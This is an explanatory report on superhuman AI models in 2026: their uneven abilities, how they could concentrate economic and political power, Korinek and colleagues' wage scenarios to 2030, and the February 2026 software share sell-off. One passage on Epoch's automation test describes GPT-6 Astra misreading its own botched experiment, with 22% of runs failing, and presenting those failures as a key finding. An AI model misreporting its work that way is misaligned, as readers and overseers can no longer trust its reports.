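# How superhuman AI models could reshape industries and concentrate economic and political power

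## What superhuman models are and how they could shift power

A superhuman AI model outperforms the best human experts at a given kind of task, but it may be poor at others. The same model can prove a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for years and then draw a chart that any competent designer would reject. Computers have beaten the best people at chess since the 1990s, with little effect on the economy. In 2026 models reached this level in parts of mathematics and computer security, where people pay for the work. People get much of their income, and some of their political influence, from doing work that others need. A model that does the work better or more cheaply can therefore shift income from workers to owners, and influence from the many to whoever controls the model.

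Superhuman models overlap with frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, but a frontier model need not outperform experts at anything. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks with many steps and little human help. Cognitive work means management, professional, sales and office jobs that consist mainly of processing information. Agents matter most for this work because it usually involves long sequences of steps rather than single questions.

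### How uneven ability is in late 2026

The clearest cases of models beating experts are in mathematics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI's AI produced the proof, whose written version is 1,147 pages long. Days earlier, a research system running on an unreleased model from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run, according to Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

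Finding software flaws is the other good example. An AI system from the security company Calif found a critical flaw in Java, a programming language common in business software, that had gone unnoticed for 12 years. Linford (2026) describes this discovery in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* and also reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused outages. Repairing flaws without breaking anything has not become as fast as finding them.

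A single model's performance can vary even within technical work. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found it three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of software tests.

The gap is wider when the tasks come from someone's actual job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models were tested on 11 tasks in five areas (graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design). The models got about the same context as a new employee, one attempt and no human help. In the October round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,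 averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is the share of the grading criteria for human employees that the output met, and that 65% still counts as a failed task because a manager would reject or revise the work. The score also doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, since the models may have met the easier criteria first.

In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but mistaking the resulting failures for a discovery is a more serious error, and harder to catch for anyone who reads only the finished report.

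A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of capability.

The Remote Labor Index gives a more favourable picture, with a stricter pass mark and a different kind of work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, a very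 large jump from Fable 5.1's 17.9%. The professional still did better than Fable 5.2 on almost three projects in five, and matching one hired freelancer is a lower bar than matching the best expert in the field.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful at tasks that take humans longer. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. How easily people can check the result is probably a better predictor of success. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an attack on software works or fails, so developers can train models on millions of graded attempts. Nobody can grade taste or judgement that way. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

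A task that a model does at 65% or even 90% of the required quality still needs a person to find and fix the faults. Once the model reaches the required quality, that person can suddenly become unnecessary. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step. Effects on jobs may therefore lag well behind test scores and then arrive abruptly, task by task. Price also limits automation, since many tasks cannot justify paying for the strongest model, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

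### Economic and political power, large and unchecked

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Economic power works through resources and lets its holder set prices, hire and dismiss people, or withhold something that others depend on. Political power works through the state and its laws, police and armies. A company that can double the price of a chip has economic power, and it also has political power if it can decide what the law on chip exports says.

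How much power someone has is separate from how well that power is checked. A government with a large majority has a great deal of power, but courts can still overrule it and voters can still remove it. An official who runs a small secret surveillance programme has far less power, but nobody can stop the programme if no judge or journalist can learn of it. When power concentrates, control passes to fewer people and fewer checks remain on how they use it. Stead and Hobbs say the extreme case begins when a small group severely disempowers most people and the resulting order reinforces itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Researchers' estimates of how likely that is differ widely.

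One of the oldest unwritten checks on power is that leaders need other people to cooperate. Rulers have needed soldiers and officials, and company heads have needed staff. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders who need that many people must persuade them that the project is at least tolerable. An AI workforce would remove much of the need for such persuasion.

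### Four routes from capability to power

The most familiar way AI could shift economic power is by replacing workers. If an insurer replaces 600 claims handlers with AI agents at a fifth of the cost, the savings go to its shareholders, to the agents' developer or, where competition forces prices down, to its customers. Economists track the result across the economy with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. The labour share can fall without wages falling. In an economy that earns $100, of which workers get $60, the labour share is 60%. If income grows to $120 and workers still get $60, their share drops to 50%, while the owners' income rises from $40 to $60. 80,000 Hours also considers the harsher case in which automation makes wages collapse.

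Scale economies favour large firms because a model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to run for one more customer. A developer that spends $10 billion on training needs $10 from each of a billion users to recover it, while a rival with a million users needs $10,000 from each. The likely result is industry concentration, which means that the largest firms hold a large part of an industry's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. For three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market:

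50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

If the two smaller firms merge, the index rises to 5,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a single dominant seller's share largely determines the index. Stead and Hobbs estimate that the American chip designer Nvidia held 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone contributes 6,889 points, however the rest of the market is divided.

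Firms in a concentrated industry can still compete fiercely on price, so economists also look at the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its cost of producing one more unit. Anthropic charges customers from $8 per million tokens (word fragments) they feed into Claude Mythos 5.2. If processing another million tokens cost the company a hypothetical $4, the markup would be 2. A high markup is weaker evidence of market power in AI than in baking, because part of the margin has to cover the cost of training.

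Both measures describe one market at a time and can miss dependence between markets. The AI supply chain runs from chip design and manufacture through cloud computing to models and the products that other firms build on them. A thousand small companies selling legal software might have an HHI close to zero while all of them rent the same model, which runs on one company's chips. A supplier that the whole industry depends on could then raise prices for all of them, or cut off a firm it dislikes.

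Restricted access, in which developers or governments offer a model only to users they have approved, gives those users abilities that others lack. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted organisations get Mythos. An approved bank can therefore use the full model to search for security flaws in its systems, while a bank without approval has to use the limited one. Anthropic has a good reason for the restriction, which is that attackers could use the same skills, but it still leaves a private company deciding who may have them.

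How long such an advantage lasts depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. With a lag that short, an exclusive ability becomes widely available fairly soon, but half a year is still enough time for a determined intelligence agency to exploit it.

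The last route turns money or information into political influence. The owner of an AI company might pay for advertisements against a candidate who wants to regulate it, or change how its chatbot answers voters' questions about that candidate. The company can then use this influence to protect the market position that made it possible, so the routes reinforce one another. 80,000 Hours also describes a slower mechanism. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their people healthy and employed, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, even where elections continued as before.

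Superhuman AI won't necessarily concentrate power. 80,000 Hours lists forces that could work against it: competition may keep giving everyone access to better models, those who fall behind may catch up, and AI could make government more transparent or direct democracy more practical. Much depends on whether one developer can get far ahead of the rest.

### When AI might replace top AI researchers

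A developer is most likely to pull ahead by automating AI research itself, since better models would then help build still better ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this will likely happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

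The group's forecasts had changed considerably. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which the takeoff happened in 2027, the year the group considered most likely, though their median dates were later. By February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the two later raised to about 75%. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

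Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mostly because of a study by METR, an independent evaluator, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for some 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which implies a 1.72-fold acceleration due to AI, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Extending the trend in different ways then gives dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028.

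The 80% is the least reliable part of the estimate. METR called it a guess and very uncertain, and the public version of the study omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests change the 1.9 to between 1.1 and 2.9. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, where models are strongest. The models Epoch tested did badly at designing experiments and interpreting the results, which is a large part of a top researcher's work. METR's own evaluators do not treat test scores as settling the question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

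The defence press also now reports dates this early. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. An older survey of AI researchers, cited by 80,000 Hours, gave even odds of AI automating all human tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, which shows how much the answer depends on the wording. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and AI experts had both underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Knowing when AI will automate research would still not be enough to predict when wages or prices will change, and some researchers expect those effects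 to depend more on how quickly organisations change than on how quickly models improve.

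## Wages and profits: an economic model of AI to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions to estimate how AI could change the split of income between workers and owners. In the most drastic scenario, the economy ends up a third larger than it would have been without AI, yet workers as a group earn about the same.

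The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, a company that sells AI, and some of the economic model's starting values come from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The results are hardly promotional, though, and prominent outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft without being asked to endorse its conclusions. In July more than 200 economists, executives and researchers had called for more research of this kind, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and think nobody can yet rule any of them out.

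### How the model works

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page for general readers, gives the example of a nurse. AI may chart a patient's vital signs by itself and help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe the patient. Either labour or capital (machines, buildings, software and AI) can perform a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. If a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and an AI system can do it for $95, the firm uses the AI system.

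When an AI does a $100 legal review for $95, the law firm's client saves only $5, but workers lose $100 in wages and the owners of the AI and the hardware gain $95 in income. An AI that did the review for $5 would remove the same $100 in wages, but it would leave $95 for people to spend on other things, some of which other workers would produce. Cheap, very capable AI can therefore be better for wages overall than AI that is barely worth using.

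All the tasks combine into the economy's total output through a production function:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ωᵢ is the task's share of spending before AI. The Σ adds up all tasks. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another when their relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. For an economy with only two equally important tasks, say design and construction, the formula then becomes much simpler:

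Output compared with today = 2 / (1/design + 1/construction)

Suppose design and construction both start at 1. If AI multiplies the amount of design by ten and construction stays the same, output rises from 1 to 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82, or by 82%. Even unlimited design could only double output, because construction would still limit how many houses get built. Economists call such tasks complements. A model that is superhuman at one task may therefore change the economy less than a model that is competent at hundreds. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, report a similar result by the economist Ben Jones, who found that broad coverage of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence.

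The value of σ also largely determines whether jobs that use AI shrink. Suppose AI lets lawyers review contracts twice as fast and the price of a review halves. With σ at 0.5, clients order 41% more reviews, which take 29% fewer hours in total. With σ at 1.5, they order 183% more reviews, which take 41% more hours. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and some of the economists who read the draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

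How much of the economy's work AI does in a scenario is the share of tasks it can affect, multiplied by how often firms actually use it for them. In the middle scenario these are 30% and 40%, so AI does 12% of all work. The model's other settings for AI are the productivity gain on each task, the fraction that AI performs without a worker, and the number of new tasks that arise for people. For the middle scenario, a first approximation of the gain in the whole economy's productivity is

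0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. The 0.60 is labour's share of costs, and the 0.45 is a logarithm that corresponds to a 57% gain on each task.

The split of this gain depends on how quickly investors can add capital. Data centres and chip factories take time to build, so in the model the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. This keeps capital scarce for a while and makes it more profitable, and the average wage in the middle scenario rises by only 1.9%, before accounting for layoffs. If investors could supply any amount of computing power at today's rate of return, competition would eventually pass the whole gain on to workers, and the average wage would rise by 5.5%.

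The model produces layoffs because workers cannot switch jobs freely and wages adjust slowly. It divides occupations into cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers and is exposed to AI, and jobs such as construction, cleaning and care, which are not exposed. A software engineer who loses a job can look for work as an electrician, but finds it much harder to get than an unemployed electrician would. Each year, cognitive wages close only half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed, so firms lay people off in the meantime. The results depend heavily on this rate of adjustment. In the most drastic scenario, fully flexible wages would drop 42% below their no-AI path and leave hardly any extra unemployment, while very rigid wages would stay slightly above that path and put 24% of cognitive workers out of work. Nobody has a good estimate of how rigid wages would be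 during such a large change, so the model is a better guide to who loses than to whether they lose through pay cuts or unemployment.

### Three scenarios and a survey

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how hard it is for displaced workers to find new jobs. The results below, from Korinek and colleagues, are for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are given as percentages above or below their levels in an economy without AI, where both would have kept growing.

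| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
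| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI resembles the internet, and its effects are hard to find in national statistics. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. No country has experienced anything like the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

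To find out which scenario the public expects, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answers were that AI would handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, people would use it for 40% of what it could do, and finding a job in a new occupation would take about eight months.

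The economists used the model to calculate GDP from each person's survey answers, rather than asking people to predict it. The median result was a GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path with 4.6% unemployment, very close to the substantial scenario. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, and because the economists used the substantial scenario's own values for everything the survey left out, such as the supply of capital.

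The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half. Two in five said AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery. A few months later, physicists affirmed OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof. People seem to expect AI to change other people's jobs more than their own. The median cognitive worker expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their own working hours, but the same group's answers about the eight tasks implied that it could do 71% of all cognitive work.

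### Where the money goes in the extreme scenario

The rounded figures for GDP and the labour share are enough to work out what happens to total income. GDP is 1.32 times its no-AI level, and workers get 45% of it instead of 60%:

Labour income: 1.32 × 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.99

Capital income: 1.32 × 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.82

Workers as a group earn about 1% less than they would have without AI, and owners of capital earn about 80% more. Korinek and colleagues, who add up the pay of the two groups of workers directly, calculate that labour income rises by 0.5% and capital income by 81.4%. The difference for labour is too small to matter. In 2025 prices, which Anthropic uses, workers would receive about $20 trillion in 2030 with or without AI, while capital income would be $24 trillion with AI instead of $13 trillion without it.

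The comparison is with a 2030 without AI. Because the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, total labour income would still be about 7% higher than in mid-2026, but cognitive wages would be a few per cent lower.

The average wage rises by 9.7% while total pay barely changes, because the average covers only people who have a job, and about 8% fewer people have one. Pay also shifts substantially from cognitive jobs to other jobs. For every $100 that all workers would have earned without AI, about $62 would have gone to cognitive jobs and $38 to other jobs. In the extreme scenario, cognitive jobs pay $43 and other jobs $57. Fewer people do cognitive work, and they earn lower wages, while electricians and carers become scarce relative to demand for their work.

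The gains would be large enough to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. If AI were less productive, compensation would be much harder to afford. In one variant, AI automates a lot of work but saves only moderately on each task, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2% higher, but restoring cognitive workers' income would use 84% of the gain.

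### What the data show so far

American workers' share of income is already at a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and firms earn from producing the country's output, and in theory it equals GDP.

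The model's 60% labour share is higher than the official 49.6% mainly because the two figures measure different things. The official figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, although much of that is pay for their work, and it is a share of a total that includes sales taxes and the wear on machines and buildings. The model divides all income between labour and capital. Korinek and colleagues start it at 60% because that is the conventional value for the United States. An economy at 49.6% on the official measure is therefore far from the extreme scenario's 45%.

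A third measure includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour, but it covers only businesses and so excludes most government employees. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve official Barr put the share at 60–65% from the end of the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001.

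Most of that fall came before generative AI. The business labour share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the latest drop, it fell from 53.7% to 52.8% in one quarter, while corporate profits rose 9% (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). That drop is larger than the whole decline by 2030 in the modest scenario, so the share evidently moves a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

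These figures also show how far pay has lagged behind productivity, since the labour share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. The fall from 53.7% to 52.8% means that productivity outgrew pay by about 1.7% in that quarter, and the fall from 63.9% in early 2000 means that it outgrew pay by 21% over 26 years. The labour share doesn't distinguish fast productivity growth from slow pay growth. If AI were the cause, productivity growth should speed up. In the model, growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises from 1% a year to 1.2%, 2.3% or 7.3% by 2030, depending on the scenario, but nearly all of the difference appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios, for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

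Payroll records can reveal effects on particular workers before national statistics do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages as mixed.

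Both findings can be true. An employer that needs less junior work can stop hiring, which hurts new graduates but leaves the pay of existing staff unchanged. The Danish data also end in 2024, when most people were using chatbots for help rather than handing whole jobs to agents. The American decline could still have other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring that happened to hit the same occupations. The model cannot be used to answer this question because it assumes everyone in an occupational group earns the same wage, regardless of age.

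### Which owners gain, and other things the model leaves out

The model estimates how much income moves from labour to capital, but not whether economic power concentrates. It assumes perfect competition, in which no firm can charge more than its costs, including a normal return on capital. It also has only one kind of capital, so a dominant chip designer earns the same rate of return as the owner of a warehouse. The extra $11 trillion of capital income could belong to millions of pension savers or to a few hundred shareholders without changing the results. Some of it could also go abroad, since foreign investors may finance part of the new capital.

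If AI companies had market power, they could keep savings that go to workers and customers in the model. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Athey and Scott Morton in which workers in countries that import AI lose first when AI displaces them and again when a monopoly supplier's prices reduce what their income buys. Market power among the firms that use AI could have a similar effect domestically.

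The large raises outside cognitive work depend on robots remaining unable to do those jobs. In the extreme scenario, builders and cleaners earn a third more because machines cannot replace them. Displaced office workers are also expected to move into these jobs, so capable robots would eliminate both the raises and that alternative employment. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. For the longer run, Agrawal and colleagues cite a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role.

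Unemployment could be higher than the model predicts, because the model leaves out the further job losses that follow when laid-off workers cut their spending. It also leaves out the demand created by the data centre boom, which pushes unemployment down. And it gives AI little role in speeding up its own development. The economists set the path of AI's abilities in advance, and faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, even the extreme assumptions may be too conservative. Some readers of the draft regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the paper underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

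The government in the model pays for research but does not respond to AI's effects on workers. It doesn't redistribute the gains or pay for retraining, and nobody lobbies it. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could pass some of the capital income on to citizens, but whether a legislature would create one is a political question. The American experience with Chinese imports is discouraging. Korinek and colleagues point out that those who gained from the trade mostly did not compensate the regions that lost jobs.

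### How quickly organisations can change

The most important objection to the extreme scenario is that firms and institutions cannot change that fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster, rather than ignore the delay or treat it as permanent. Two of the three made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

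The extreme scenario depends more on firms adopting AI faster than on AI becoming more capable. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's work and that firms used it for 10% of that, so AI did about 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario it does 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. That requires the share of work AI can affect to grow about 3.6-fold and the rate at which firms use it to grow sixfold. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but firms adopted it only as fast as in the modest one, it would do 10% of all work, less than in the substantial scenario, and the productivity gain would be only about a third of the extreme scenario's.

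Defenders of the extreme scenario have some good answers. People have taken up language models faster than most earlier technologies, and the scenario's adoption rate of 60% is below the recent pace for the strongest models. Established companies may not have to reorganise if new ones replace them. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Chatterji, Rock and Talamás, who argue that large firms lose some of their traditional advantages once any start-up can rent genius-level AI. The scenario also already includes a good deal of friction, because physical work stays entirely human and, since tasks are complements, limits the growth AI can deliver.

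The assumption that AI performs 90% of its tasks without a worker is harder to defend. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. Models would have to improve a great deal at such work before firms could stop checking it, and there is little time for that before 2030. The arguments for slow adoption therefore give quite strong reason to doubt the scenario's date, but much weaker reason to doubt that the economy could get there in the 2030s.

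A later date would probably also mean higher wages, because investors would have more time to build data centres and power plants. Capital would then be less scarce, and its owners would keep less of the gain. When Korinek and colleagues let capital expand without limit in the extreme scenario, the average wage ended up 30% above its no-AI path instead of 10%, though the labour share still fell to 49%.

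## The software industry after the share sell-off of February 2026

In early February 2026, software companies lost almost a trillion dollars of market value in about a week. Investors feared that AI agents would replace the companies' products, or the people who use them. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI makes the owners of capital richer as a group, but some owners can still lose heavily. In this sell-off, the most exposed owners were shareholders in companies that charge for each office worker who uses their software.

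### What Anthropic released and how investors reacted

In January, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent that reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer. At first, only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). On January 30, the company added plug-ins, packages of instructions, commands and data connections that fit the agent to a particular job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists 11 open-source plug-ins for work such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support. The legal plug-in reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance.

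The steepest falls came the following Tuesday. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each lost more than 15%, while FactSet, a financial data company, and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, each lost more than 10% (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). Most regained a little on Wednesday. On Thursday, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and FactSet dropped another 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*).

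Estimates of the total loss depend on which companies and days are counted. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reports a loss of almost $1 trillion over seven days for the companies in one software fund. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (Reuters, 2026) reports a loss of about $830 billion over six trading days for the software companies in the S&P 500. Those six days began on January 28, two days before the plug-ins came out, so the plug-ins cannot explain the whole fall. One analyst told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices also led other investors to sell.

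Big software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow had not reported losing customers to AI. Share prices can collapse without any such loss because they depend on the profits that investors expect for decades to come. A standard approximation for a company whose profit grows steadily is

Value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

If investors require a 10% return and expect profits to grow 5% a year, a company with an annual profit of $1 billion is worth $20 billion. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, it is worth $14.3 billion, or 29% less, even though its business has not changed.

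### Why agents threaten software revenue

Many makers of business software charge per user, or "seat". Suppose an insurer pays $100 a month for each of its 1,000 customer service staff to use a program that tracks customers' cases. AI agents then take over 40% of the cases, and the insurer cuts its staff to 600. The software company would have to raise its price to about $167 per user a month to keep the same revenue.

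The software company could instead sell the agents itself and charge for each case they handle. If each of the 400 departed employees handled 500 cases a month, the agents would handle 2.4 million a year. The table is based on assumed costs to the company of $20 a month for each seat and 30 cents for each case the agents handle, with most of the 30 cents going to a model maker in fees.

| | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost | Gross profit |
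|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | $1,200,000 | $240,000 | $960,000 |
| 600 users, agents from another supplier | $720,000 | $144,000 | $576,000 |
| 600 users, plus own agents at 50 cents a case | $1,920,000 | $864,000 | $1,056,000 |
| 600 users, plus own agents at 40 cents a case | $1,680,000 | $864,000 | $816,000 |

The insurer would pay 50 cents, because if the 400 employees cost $60,000 each, it saves $24 million a year in wages and pays $1.2 million for the agents. Charging by use therefore lets software companies draw on wage budgets, which are far larger than software budgets. But their margins fall, because an agent may call a model many times to finish one task. If competition then cuts the price by ten cents, gross profit is 15% lower than before the agents arrived, even though revenue is 40% higher. *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, cites the head of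 a software company who also warned that finding a valuable use for AI does not guarantee lasting high profits.

Customers could also build their own tools. In the year before the sell-off, coding agents changed how programmers work, and a company that can get a usable expense-approval program written in an afternoon has less reason to rent one. Even if it never writes the program, being able to helps it negotiate a discount when its contract comes up for renewal.

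Model makers can also sell the finished service themselves. 刘 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as both suppliers and competitors of the software companies that build on their models. An employee who asks Claude to update a sales record may never open the sales software again. The customer still needs the software to store the records, but its maker loses the daily contact through which it sold upgrades and extra products. The research company Gartner estimated in July that by 2030 AI agents will threaten up to $234 billion of spending on business applications sold by subscription, about a fifth of the total, though it does not expect the industry to disappear.

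### What protects the established companies

Large organisations have built their routines around the software they already use. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Zahn that a company with thousands of employees can't simply switch to an AI model. Gartner similarly thought in February that Cowork could disrupt individual office tasks but could not replace the systems that run critical operations.

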